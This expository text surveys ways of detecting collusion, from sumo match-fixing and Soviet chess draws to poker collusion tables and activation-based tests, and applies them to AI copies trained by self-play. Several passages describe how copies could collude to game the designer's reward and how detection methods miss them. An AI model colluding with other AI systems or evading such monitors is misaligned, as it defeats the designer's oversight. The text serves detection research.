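The best-known example is *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002), a study of professional sumo in Japan. The top divisions hold six tournaments a year, in which about 66 wrestlers fight 15 bouts each. Wrestlers who win eight or more bouts rise in the official ranking, which determines salary, and the rest fall.

Each additional win is worth about three places in the ranking, except the eighth, which is worth about 11. Duggan and Levitt estimate that one place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. Suppose a wrestler with a 7-7 record meets one with an 8-6 record on the last day. Winning is worth about $33,000 to the first wrestler and $9,000 to the second, so the pair is about $24,000 better off if the first one wins. This gain comes at other wrestlers' expense, because when one wrestler gains a place in the ranking, another loses one.

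Duggan and Levitt collected almost every bout in these divisions from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts among 281 wrestlers. If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. Together they make 38.2%, close to the expected 39.2%, so it looks as though more than a third of the wrestlers who should have finished with seven wins finished with eight.

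Wrestlers differ in strength, so Duggan and Levitt also made a more careful comparison. They counted a wrestler as on the margin if the remaining bouts could still decide whether that wrestler reached eight wins. They then looked at bouts with one such wrestler and measured how much more often that wrestler won than in other bouts between the same two people:

| Day of the tournament | Excess wins, in percentage points |
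|---|---|
| 11 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 7.3 |
| 13 | 11.6 |
| 14 | 16.8 |
| 15 | 26.0 |

The standard errors are about two points, so only the figure for day 11 could easily be due to chance. Fixing an even bout raises the intended winner's probability of winning from 50% to 100%. If fixing explains all of the excess of about 25 points on the last day, wrestlers fixed about half of these bouts.

### Fixing or trying harder

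A wrestler who needs an eighth win also has a reason to try harder, which would raise the win rate without any collusion. Duggan and Levitt's most persuasive answer comes from what happened when the same two wrestlers met again. The table shows how the wrestler who had been on the margin did in nearby meetings, in percentage points relative to meetings further in the past:

| Meeting | If the wrestler won the bout on the margin | If the wrestler lost it |
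|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| First meeting after | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| Second meeting after | +3.1 | −6.1 |

Wrestlers who won on the margin did about 10 points worse the next time they faced that opponent, and then recovered. Those who lost showed no similar drop. This is what we'd expect if the winners were repaying a favour. Trying harder in one bout is no reason to do badly in the next, and other wrestlers don't tend to lose to opponents they have just beaten.

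Duggan and Levitt estimate that winners gave back about two-thirds of their excess wins in this way, apparently by comparing the 10-point drop with an average excess of 15 points. But that drop applies only to wrestlers who won on the margin. Across all pairs the drop is about 7 points, so the share is probably closer to half. Either figure suggests that some opponents received another form of payment, such as cash, though the results can't show this.

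Press coverage provides another test. Former wrestlers made widely reported allegations of match-fixing in 1996 and again in 1999 and 2000. The excess wins disappeared in the three tournaments held while attention was strongest, although wrestlers needed an eighth win just as much. Three tournaments is a small sample, though, and in the simplest comparison the 19-point fall in the excess has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 33.

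Two former wrestlers had also publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the 29 met and one was on the margin, that wrestler's win rate was 26 percentage points higher than usual. Duggan and Levitt found no significant excess in bouts involving any of the 14. Honest wrestlers also benefit from an eighth win, so if extra effort explained the excess, they should have shown one too. This is strong evidence of fixing, unless the former wrestlers based their lists on the same results.

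Other patterns are less decisive. The excess vanished when the opponent was in the running for a tournament prize. Such an opponent had more to lose by throwing the bout, but would also try harder to win. Wrestlers on the margin also won more often in bouts between some pairs of training stables than others. If their win rate was 10 percentage points higher in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler on the margin was about three points more likely to win a given bout between them. Duggan and Levitt take this as a sign that some stables had standing arrangements with each other.

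The evidence gives only mixed support to the theory of repeated games. Threats should work best between wrestlers who meet often, but pairs that had met more often in the previous year did not show a larger excess. Wrestlers in the last year of their careers, who have little future to protect, did slightly but not significantly worse on the margin.

Duggan and Levitt also consider whether opponents lost on purpose out of kindness to someone who needed the win more. They think this is unlikely, because losing costs the opponent about $10,000. In self-play, kindness wouldn't be an innocent explanation, because a policy that goes easy on whichever copy has more to gain raises the copies' joint return and leaves the designer worse off.

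### The text messages of 2011

Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, extended the analysis to about 390,000 bouts from 1989 to 2012, including those of trainees in the lower divisions. For wrestlers in the top divisions but below the highest ranks, they found that the excess fell over time:

| Period | Excess on day 15 | Excess over the last three days |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27.2 | 18.4 |
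| March 2000 to January 2011 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

In February 2011, text messages proved that sumo wrestlers had been fixing bouts. The messages were on phones that police had seized while investigating betting on baseball. The sumo association cancelled its spring tournament and sanctioned 23 people, including 19 wrestlers it told to retire.

Hori and Iwamoto conclude that fixing then fell to a level that statistics can't detect. But the last period covers only eight tournaments, and the standard error of the 3.2-point figure is 3.4. The data therefore rule out the much higher fixing rate of the 1990s, but not a continuation of the previous decade's rate.

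The messages also provided a way to check the statistical method against evidence other than match results. Between 2000 and 2011, the excess over the last three days was 4.5 points when the association later sanctioned neither wrestler, 12.2 when it sanctioned one, and 20.5 when it sanctioned both. Excess wins therefore seem to measure fixing. The 4.5 points when neither was sanctioned could come from wrestlers the investigation missed, extra effort, or both.

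A jump in the payoff isn't enough to cause collusion. Trainees fight seven bouts per tournament, and the fourth win affects their rank much as the eighth does in the top divisions. Yet Hori and Iwamoto found no excess among trainees in any period. They point out that trainees have little money to buy a win and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they can't easily repay a favour. Late in a tournament, trainees usually face someone with an identical record, who needs the win just as much. The lack of an excess is further evidence against the effort explanation, although trainees have less money at stake.

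Collusion can also occur where there is no jump. Grand champions normally win far more than eight bouts, so a test based on the eighth win would miss most of any match-fixing they did. *Are yokozuna sacred?* (Hori and Iwamoto, 2013) reports statistical evidence that they too fixed bouts.

If the special value of the eighth win causes fixing, removing that value should reduce it. Dietl, Lang and Werner (2008) report roughly this pattern in *Corruption in Professional Sumo*. The eighth win lost its special effect on rank from 2000 to 2003 and then regained it. Fixing declined after January 2000 and reappeared between 2003 and 2006. Playing Pasts, a sports-history website, gives their estimates of the excess as 13% in the five years before the change and 9% after the special effect returned.

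Hori and Iwamoto doubt that the importance of a winning record changed so much. The insiders' allegations were fresh in 2000, and wrestlers may instead have become less afraid of exposure by 2003.

### Draws between Soviet chess players

In chess, a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so two players can't increase their combined points by agreeing to draw. But in a long tournament, a quick draw saves them energy and removes the risk of losing, while their rivals have to play full games. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) describes this as a large advantage because such tournaments are exhausting.

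Western players suspected Soviet players of colluding in the 1950s and 1960s. At a 1952 world championship qualifying tournament in Saltsjöbaden, Sweden, all ten games between Soviet players ended in draws, and only one lasted more than 22 moves. Soviet players took the top five places, according to *Calculating Collusion* (2010) on the World Chess Championship Blog.

Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, tested the suspicion with tournament games from 1940 to 1978. They predicted results from the players' ratings and compared international qualifying tournaments with Soviet national championships, an approach they had set out in a 2006 draft. The national championships are a useful comparison because all the players were Soviet, so draws could not help them as a group against foreigners.

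The results were consistent with Soviet players colluding to draw and inconsistent with normal competition. Moul and Nye then simulated the five main Candidates tournaments of the period, which selected the challenger for the world title. Soviet players won all five. In the simulations, the probability of such a sweep was 60% with collusion and 25% without. The sweep itself is therefore weak evidence of collusion, which makes it only 2.4 times as likely. The 60% figure was 75% in the 2006 draft, so the estimate also depends a good deal on the details of the analysis.

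The World Chess Championship Blog objects that the draft's ratings were unreliable. Soviet and Western players seldom met, so their ratings may not have been on the same scale. Before the 1953 Candidates tournament, the ratings put the Swedish player Gideon Ståhlberg within two points of David Bronstein, but Ståhlberg finished last and Bronstein tied for second. Errors like this affect the draft's estimate that collusion cut the American Samuel Reshevsky's chance of winning that tournament from 27% to 8%.

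The blog also criticises the draft for leaving out games by unrated players, most of which were played in Soviet championships. According to the blog, the stronger player won most of these games. But if that is true, leaving them out made draws look more common in Soviet championships than they were, and so made the excess of draws abroad look smaller. Correcting this error would therefore strengthen the case for collusion.

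Hankin (2020), in *A generalization of the Bradley–Terry model for draws in chess*, avoids historical ratings altogether. His model treats a draw as if it were a third competitor. If two players have strengths a and b and the draw has strength D, the probabilities are

first player wins: a / (a + b + D)

draw: D / (a + b + D).

The player with the white pieces gets some extra strength. To look for collusion, one can estimate a separate draw strength for the suspected pairs. *1963 World Chess Championships*, in the hyper2 documentation, does this for games between Soviet players at a 1962 qualifying tournament. If a and b are both 1, a draw strength of 2 means that half of all games are drawn, while a strength of 18 means that 90% are.

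Hankin applied his model to the 1962 Candidates tournament in Curaçao, where Tigran Petrosian, Efim Geller and Paul Keres drew all 12 of their games with one another. He found evidence of collusion, with a p-value below 0.00001, using only that tournament's results.

Such a small p-value rules out luck but doesn't explain why the players drew. If each game had a 50% chance of a draw, the probability of 12 draws in 12 games would be 1 in 4,096. If these three players were cautious enough to normally draw 80% of their games with each other, it would be 7%. *Did the Soviets Collude Against Bobby Fischer?* collects testimony on both sides. The Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh called draws a matter of style, and according to a 1962 report, the three had often drawn with one another before. Viktor Korchnoi, another Soviet player at Curaçao, later wrote that Petrosian had arranged the draws. The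 article concludes that the draws gave the three an advantage over everyone else, but that it is unclear whether they had an explicit agreement.

The 1962 report also noted that drawing suited the Soviet players only because Fischer started badly. If he had won his first few games, they would have fallen further behind with every draw. A test closer to the sumo design could therefore check whether the same players drew less often when an outsider was leading. Caution alone would not explain why draws were more common only when they helped the group.

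Any test based on draws also needs to account for the players' strength. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that about 95% of games between top-rated players in international correspondence chess end in draws, a far higher share than between weaker players. The statistician Mark Glickman told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that earlier rating models did not account for this. In self-play the two players are always equally strong, and both improve during training, so a rising share of draws may show only that the model is getting better at the game.

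### Betting odds as a forecast

In sports with large betting markets, monitors can compare bookmakers' odds with a computer model's forecast. The model estimates each side's chance of winning from its strength and, during the match, from the score and the time left. The odds also imply a probability, after the monitor adjusts for the bookmakers' profit margin. People who have fixed a match usually bet on it, and their bets can push the odds away from the forecast. If the model gives a team a 40% chance of losing and the odds imply 60%, the monitor has a reason to investigate.

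The odds can also move for innocent reasons, such as an injury that the model doesn't know about. Because most matches are honest, even a fairly accurate monitor produces many false alarms. Suppose fixers target 50 matches out of 10,000, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 40 fixed matches and about 100 honest ones, so about seven in ten alerts will be false. It will also miss any fix that nobody bets on, such as two wrestlers trading wins.

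Self-play has no betting market, but a researcher could predict a game's result from how each policy does against other opponents. The same arithmetic would apply when searching thousands of training games for a few suspicious ones. But false alarms would be easier to resolve, because the researcher could have the same policies play again as often as needed.

### When one result suits both teams

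At the 1982 football World Cup, West Germany met Austria in Gijón in the last match of their group. Algeria had played its final group match the day before, so both teams knew that a West German win by one or two goals would put them both through and eliminate Algeria. West Germany scored after ten minutes, the teams made little effort to score again, and the match ended 1–0. From the next World Cup onwards, the last two matches in each group started at the same time.

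The teams didn't need an agreement to play this way. At 1–0, West Germany would have gone out if Austria had equalised, and Austria if it had conceded two more goals. Neither had much to gain from scoring, and a more open game could have eliminated either team. This resembles the draw-bonus game with a draw worth more than 0.65, where playing safe is the best response to a safe partner even in a single game. Algeria lost its place whether or not the two teams had discussed the result, so the match fits the definition of implicit collusion.

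Tournament rules can create or remove such situations. FIFA originally planned groups of three for the 2026 World Cup. One team in a group of three always sits out the last match, so starting matches at the same time can't help. If two teams go through and the team sitting out has lost to one opponent and drawn with the other, a draw in the last match sends both opponents through.

In 2023 FIFA changed the plan to 12 groups of four, so that the last two matches in each group could start together. The eight best third-placed teams would also go through, which left some room for results that suited both teams. If two teams with three points each met in their last match, a draw would take both to four, which would usually be enough to go through. Teams in the last groups to finish would know more precisely what they needed, because they could see the other groups' results.

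An analyst can identify these matches beforehand by working out which results would let both teams advance. The same analysis is a useful first step with any reward scheme, including one for self-play, because it shows where to look for collusion.

### Switching off the draw bonus

To apply the sumo design to self-play, a researcher needs a point where the joint payoff jumps, and then checks whether the results change sharply there too. This is simple in the draw-bonus game because the designer can switch the bonus on or off by setting each player's payoff for a draw to 0.6 or 0.5. The pair gains from a draw only when the bonus is on, but attacking is a player's best response in a single game either way. Suppose the designer trains a model on both versions and tells it before each game how much a draw is worth. A model that maximises its own score in each game should attack in both. If it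 plays safe with its copy when a draw is worth 0.6 and attacks when a draw is worth 0.5, its behaviour follows the joint payoff. Repeated play should produce the same pattern, because threats can support safe play only while the bonus is on.

Sumo wrestlers know when they need one more win, but a finished policy that receives no information about the value of a draw will play the same way after the designer changes that value. For such a policy, the alternative is to train separate models with and without the bonus. Each kind needs several training runs, because even a million games from one model show only how that model turned out.

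Sample size is less of a problem with a single model whose input includes the bonus. Two copies can quickly play 32,000 short games, whereas sumo took 11 years to produce that many bouts. If the share of draws rose from 10% to 12% when the bonus was on, the difference would be more than four standard errors with 10,000 independent games in each condition.

In more complex games, an increase in draws could have an innocent explanation, much like effort in sumo. A player that considers only its own score has less reason to take risks when a draw is worth more. The designer can test this by taking the first player's bonus for a draw out of the second player's score, so that a draw pays 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The first player's payoffs stay the same, but the pair no longer gains from a draw. If the first player faces the same fixed partner under both rules and can see both players'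 payoffs, a change in how often it plays safe would suggest that it had been responding to the joint gain.

The reversal that exposed the sumo wrestlers is less likely to appear between copies. A wrestler who throws a bout has to wait for his opponent to return the favour, but in a draw both copies receive the bonus immediately. A reversal might still appear in long episodes if only one copy could benefit from each game, because the copies could then take turns winning.

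A policy could also collude without any jump in its share of draws. If most of its training games gave the bonus for draws, it might learn to always play safe and ignore the stated value of a draw. Its share of draws would then stay high after the designer removed the bonus, just as it would for a policy that was merely cautious.

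## Finding collusion in records of play

A full record of a game contains every move as well as the result. An investigator can use the moves to estimate how much each player helped or harmed each of the others, without needing a special threshold like the eighth win in sumo. Most methods for doing this assume several players, separate minds and a mostly honest population. Self-play between two copies meets none of these assumptions.

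### How each move affects the other players

Mazrooei and colleagues start from a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in the game. Every move changes these estimates. Adding up the changes over a game, separately for each player who moved and each player affected, gives what they call a collusion table. The entry for the effect of player k on player j is

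C(j, k) = the sum, over k's moves, of (V_j after the move − V_j before it),

where V_j is the estimate for player j. Chance events, such as the deal of the cards, get their own column. In the paper's example, three players play one game:

| | A's moves | B's moves | C's moves | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| Effect on B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
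| Effect on C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The paper prints C's effect on A as +2, but its totals and scores require +1. The game is zero-sum, so each column adds up to zero.

C won this game and A and B lost, but only because C was lucky. A and B helped each other and harmed C. The total-impact score measures this by adding the four entries that show how a pair's moves affected the pair itself. For A and B, it is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12. With three players, the score also equals the third player's loss from the pair's moves, here 5 + 7.

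The marginal-impact score compares each pair member's effect on its partner with its average effect on the players outside the pair. A's moves helped B by 8 and hurt C by 5, a difference of 13. B's moves helped A by 13 and hurt C by 7, a difference of 20. The pair's score is the sum, 33. The other two pairs have negative scores on both measures.

### Fourteen poker players

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human games with known colluders, so they used an algorithm that learns by self-play to create players for a small three-player version of Texas Hold'em. To make two players collude, the researchers rewarded each for its own winnings plus 0.9 times its partner's.

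A colluding pair wins much more when this weight is larger. *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012) reports that a pair together won about 4 thousandths of a big blind per hand with a weight of 0.3, 10 thousandths with 0.5 and 59 thousandths with 0.9. The weight has the same effect as the leak λ in a faulty self-play update, so in this game the players would have learned very little collusion from a leak of 0.3.

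There were seven kinds of player, each in a strong and a weak version. Two of them colluded, but only with each other. One played normally and two played defensively. The last two were accidental colluders, which always played as if they were colluding with the player on their right or on their left, whoever that was. Each of the 364 possible trios played a million hands, and the researchers averaged the scores for each of the 91 pairs. They did this with two value functions, one based on a strong strategy and one on a weaker strategy. The table gives the results in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

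| Pair | Total impact, strong | Total impact, weaker | Marginal impact, strong | Marginal impact, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 101 | 89 | 109 | 111 |
| Weak colluders | 39 | 31 | 45 | 42 |
| Two right-helpers, strong and weak | 38 | 35 | 120 | 124 |
| Left-helper and right-helper, both strong | 35 | 37 | 22 | 35 |
| Highest-scoring other pair | 9 | 13 | 5 | 14 |

The same four pairs came first every time, even when the researchers used only 100,000 hands per trio. The weak colluders lost about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average, so a search for unusually successful players would have missed them.

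Mazrooei and colleagues present the method as a way to decide whom to investigate, and leave a human expert to clear the accidental colluders. With copies, the expert can't rely on intent, because a policy that always helps the player on its right will help its own copy whenever the copy sits there. The pair's joint return matters instead, and a high score doesn't guarantee that it rises. According to Mazrooei's thesis, two such players lost about 0.029 big blinds per hand when they played together. Mazrooei also tested colluders so weak that they knew only whether their cards were good or bad. They gained nothing by colluding, and none of the thesis's five scores detected them.

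The scores depend on a suitable value function. Mazrooei had three players use the same honest strategy and calculated the table with two different value functions. No entry was larger than about 1.5 with a value function based on similar play, but entries ranged from −359 to +572 with one that assumed everyone would call every bet. In a further test with the second value function, two colluders had a total impact of 401, but one of them had a total impact of 456 with an honest player.

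### Moves that vary together

A value function can be hard to build, so Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look only at the actions. They measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one player's action reduces uncertainty about another's. For actions X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = the sum over x and y of p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

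where p(x, y) is how often the two actions occur together. It is zero if the players choose independently.

In the penny game, for example, two teammates have a mutual information of 0 bits if each tosses their own coin and 1 bit if both follow a shared hidden coin. Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure detected different levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and was also effective in poker. But mutual information doesn't show who gains or loses from the coordination.

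### Prices that don't fit competition

An investigator can also test whether players behave as competitors would. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) presents a test for a regulator who sees two sellers' prices and demand shocks, but not the sellers' payoffs.

The regulator first estimates how far each pair of prices is from the equilibrium of a single round, using whichever demand function makes these distances smallest overall. Competing sellers may miss the equilibrium slightly, and the test assumes that their misses follow an exponential distribution, in which small misses are common and large ones rare. It then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the estimated misses and the best-fitting exponential one. A gap above a threshold counts as evidence against competition. The simulated results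 include these:

| Observations | Gap, competing sellers | Gap, colluding sellers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.317 | 0.261 | 0.325 |
| 20 | 0.206 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
| 50 | 0.089 | 0.301 | 0.150 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.335 | 0.047 |

The competing sellers passed the test at every sample size, and the colluding sellers failed it at sample sizes of 20 or more. Each figure comes from a single simulation, so the table doesn't give reliable error rates. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that a failed test is not proof of collusion.

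The test can fail to detect collusion because it estimates the average miss from the same data and so checks only the shape of the distribution. With ten observations, it cleared the colluding sellers even though their estimated average miss was about 8.3, compared with the 0.05 that the researchers used to simulate competition. The designer of a self-play game knows the payoffs and can measure the size of the misses directly.

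*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes an audit that needs only one seller's record. It measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one, while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Nobody can observe what the seller would have sold at other prices, so the pricing algorithm has to keep extra data for the auditor. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found that a regulator who knows very little about the seller's costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

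These problems disappear in a simple self-play game, because the designer can calculate what every other move would have earned. In the draw-bonus game, a player who plays safe against a safe copy gets 0.6 but could have had 0.65, so its regret is 0.05 per game. The audit detects this pair even if threats sustain the safe play, because it treats the partner's recorded moves as fixed. But if a draw is worth 0.7, safe play is the best reply to safe play, so regret is zero and the audit misses the collusion. It also flags players that are merely unskilled, since overlooking better moves produces regret too.

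### Teams that recognise each other

Some colluders reveal themselves by how they identify their partners. In 2004 and 2005, researchers organised new tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes how members of a team can recognise one another by an agreed sequence of opening moves. Rogers and colleagues explain in an earlier account that the new rules prompted this approach by letting each researcher enter several players. The players couldn't communicate outside the game, and the tournament sometimes changed a move at random. According to Lewis (2004), the University of Southampton team used coding theory to make its signals survive such errors.

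In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich (2006) report that the Southampton entries took the top three of 223 places in 2004. The best scored 117,057 points, and grim trigger came fourth with 100,611.

Slany and Kienreich entered a team with one leader and many followers. The leader opens by cooperating and a follower opens by defecting. The leader's next two moves encode how many rounds will pass before they must identify themselves again. Until then, the follower cooperates while the leader defects. Followers defect against everyone else. With 20 followers, the leader won the main league in 2005. A related entry came fifth, and the organisers apparently didn't notice that it belonged to a team.

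A score based on points would be misleading for this team. The leader and follower together earn 5 points per round, all of which go to the leader, while two ordinary cooperators earn 6, or 3 each. The team gave up points to improve its leader's rank, so an investigator has to measure whatever the players are competing for.

Handshakes can also appear by accident. In a 2005 league that allowed only one entry per person, two of the lowest-ranked strategies kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them. Slany and Kienreich suspected collusion because this began after a short opening sequence. But the two strategies had done the same for Slany and Kienreich's own entry, which they knew was not colluding. They concluded that their suspicion was probably wrong, and that the winner and their own entry had both triggered the behaviour by trying to recover from mutual defection.

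Slany and Kienreich also argue that detecting collusion is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer in every case. They define collusion as a pattern in which, after a certain number of moves, one program defects for a certain number of moves while the other cooperates. For any computer program M, one can build a first player that runs M and, only if M finishes, cooperates once and then defects, and a second player that always cooperates. The pattern appears exactly when M finishes. A procedure that could recognise the pattern for every pair of programs could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

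The proof shows that no procedure can detect this pattern in every possible pair of programs, even with their source code. It doesn't apply to players that must move within a fixed time in a game of limited length, such as language models with a limit on the length of their answers, because an investigator can run them and check for the pattern. The practical obstacle is the number of situations to check. A handshake of 20 moves is one of about a million possible openings in the prisoner's dilemma, and a handshake in words could be much harder to find. The pattern can also appear without collusion, as it does whenever a player that always defects meets one that always cooperates. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that formal methods alone can't decide what counts as collusion.

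A policy trained only against copies of itself doesn't need a handshake, meaning a signal that lets copies recognize each other, because every opponent it meets in training is a copy. The absence of handshakes in its training games is therefore not evidence that the copies compete honestly.

### Adding the designer to the table

A collusion table for two players in a zero-sum game can't reveal anything. The players' gains and losses cancel, so the total-impact score is always zero. The marginal-impact score averages over the players outside the pair, but there are none, so the formula divides by zero.

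A total impact of zero is correct if training uses only the game's payoffs as rewards. But training may reward something else, as when Liao and colleagues' filter kept both players' transcripts after an even split. The table should therefore use the rewards that affect the update and include a third row for the designer. One way to fill this row is to subtract the total reward the copies received for an outcome from the total the designer meant to give.

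In the draw-bonus game, suppose the designer meant every game to pay out 1 in total, and the value function assumes that both players attack. Each copy starts with an estimate of 0.5. If copy 1 plays safe, its estimate falls to 0.35 and its partner's rises to 0.65. If copy 2 then plays safe too, both end with 0.6, and the designer has paid 0.2 too much. The copies really move at the same time, so it is fairest to average this calculation with the one in which copy 2 goes first:

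| | Copy 1's move | Copy 2's move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on copy 1 | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Effect on copy 2 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Effect on the designer | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

Each copy gives up 0.10 so that its partner gains 0.20. The total-impact score is 0.20 and the marginal-impact score is 0.60. For two attackers, every entry is zero.

The designer's row also separates collusion from the cooperation the designer wants. If two negotiators make a good trade and earn the points that the designer meant to give for it, the designer loses nothing. If 16 samples each earn an agreement reward of 1 for the same wrong answer, the designer has given out 16 points for an answer worth 0. This calculation requires a grounded reward, or at least a clear statement of how many points each outcome should have earned.

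The value function must come from a different policy than the one under investigation. This rules out the value function that many training programs learn as they go. An accurate value function for a policy already takes that policy's usual moves into account, so on average those moves don't change the estimates. For two copies that always play safe, the estimate is 0.6 both before and after each move, and every entry in the table is zero. A better source is a policy trained on the version of the game in which a draw is worth 0.5.

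### Correlated moves from shared weights

Mutual information assumes that honest players would choose independently, but shared weights make even honest copies choose alike.

A test that treats high mutual information between two copies' actions as a sign of collusion can flag honest copies and miss colluding ones. Suppose two copies set prices in a market where demand is high half the time, and the competitive price is 10 when demand is high and 6 when it is low. Two honest copies that both see the demand always charge the same price, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common prices. Two colluding copies that always charge 12 have zero mutual information because their prices never vary.

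Measuring mutual information separately for high and low demand would avoid flagging the honest pair, whose prices don't vary within each level of demand either. But it would still miss the colluders. If two copies move at the same time, receive the same input and sample their moves independently, their moves are independent given that input, whatever they have learned. It is more useful to compare the copies' prices with those an honest policy would charge at the same level of demand. Here the colluders overcharge by 2 when demand is high and by 6 when it is low.

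Correlation can still expose copies that coordinate through irrelevant information. If two teammates in the penny game show heads on even dates and tails on odd ones, the mutual information between their choices over many days is 1 bit. It drops to zero if the investigator looks at each date separately. The investigator should therefore hold fixed only the facts an honest player would need, which don't include the date.

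### No honest majority

Many detection systems look for players who behave differently from everyone else. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to an online game in which about 20 teams fight until one is left. The researchers looked at pairs of opponents who often landed near each other, finished in neighbouring places, had previously played on the same team, or kept appearing in the same matches. They then used an algorithm to pick out the pairs easiest to separate from the rest.

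In three days of data from 173,603 players, the algorithm flagged 288 pairs. The game's designers judged that 14 of the 20 most unusual pairs were probably colluding. In a second data set, they confirmed 16 of the top 20 as colluders. Some other flagged pairs were unusual for innocent reasons, such as finishing many places apart. The method works because colluders are rare, and the designers estimated that the game had about 500 colluders a month.

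In self-play, every game comes from the same policy. If that policy plays safe 99% of the time in the draw-bonus game, both copies play safe in about 9,800 of 10,000 games. An algorithm that looks for unusual games would flag the other 200, in which at least one copy did what the designer wanted. To make the safe games the unusual ones, the investigator could add many games played by the model before self-play, or by policies trained without the draw bonus. The investigator could also compare the self-play games with games in which the trained policy meets a new partner.

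When a game has more than two copies, any two can be compared with the rest. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) applies this comparison to the models' internal activations. The method translates each agent's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say. It then measures how strongly two agents share a concept and subtracts how strongly they share it with the other agents, much as the marginal-impact score subtracts a player's effect on outsiders. In a simplified version with four agents, a concept such as concealment scores 1 for a pair if only those two have it, and 0 if all four do.

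The test used groups of four agents running on the same model, with two of the agents privately instructed to collude. The method scored a group with colluders higher than a group without them 92.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on labelled examples of collusion did so 99.3% of the time. When the method detected a group with colluders, it almost always split the four agents into the correct pairs, but with only four agents it can't tell which pair is colluding.

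When the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, accuracy fell to 0.519, though the researchers observed each agent only once in these tests. Honest agents in similar roles also share concepts that the others don't. The same problem would arise in self-play between an attacker and a defender or a task-setter and a solver. If self-play has taught all four copies the same collusive habit, they may all share the same concepts, so no pair would stand out. Replacing two of them with copies of the model from before self-play would make the other two stand out, but the method assumes that all agents have the same weights, and nobody has tested how well it works when they don't.

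## Tests that change the partner, the play or the score

Besides analysing records of games, a researcher who has the trained policies can give a policy a new partner, force a copy to make a move it would not have chosen, train an opponent to beat the policy, or score the same games by a different rule.

### Replacing the partner

The most common test, which pairs policies from separate training runs, comes from research on cooperative games. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Copies trained together settle on a 1-point lever, but policies from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. A player who expects to meet a stranger should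 choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

In cross-play, policies from separate training runs play each other. The cross-play gap is a policy's score with a copy of itself minus its score with policies from other runs. In the lever game, the gap is 0.89.

To reduce the gap, Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play, a training method that randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of a game for each player. In Hanabi these are the card colours, so copies can't easily agree on a private meaning for one particular colour. The researchers started from a leading learning method called the Simplified Action Decoder. They tried it with and without Other-Play, and with and without an extra task of predicting which cards were playable. They trained 12 policies for each combination, varying the random seed and the network design. The highest possible score is 25:

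| Training method | Score with a copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores that policies get with copies of themselves are almost no help in predicting how they will differ in cross-play. Cross-play scores are low because of private conventions. For example, one policy hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

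A small gap among similar runs doesn't guarantee success with other partners. Hu and colleagues had 20 people play with a policy trained by ordinary self-play. It had scored 20.99 in cross-play with runs that differed only in seed, but averaged 9.15 with people. An Other-Play policy averaged 15.75 with the same people.

The size of the gap also depends on training settings that have nothing to do with collusion. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, varied the bonus a policy receives during training for keeping its moves random. With a small bonus, two-player Hanabi policies scored 24.51 with a copy and 15.45 in cross-play. With a bonus five times as large, they scored 24.48 with a copy and 24.45 in cross-play. The researchers prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training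 run to the same policy.

If every run ended at the same collusive policy, the gap would be zero even though the policies were colluding. This could realistically happen in the draw-bonus game, because always playing safe doesn't require a private convention. If policies from different runs all learn to play safe, they will draw with each other just as they draw with their own copies.

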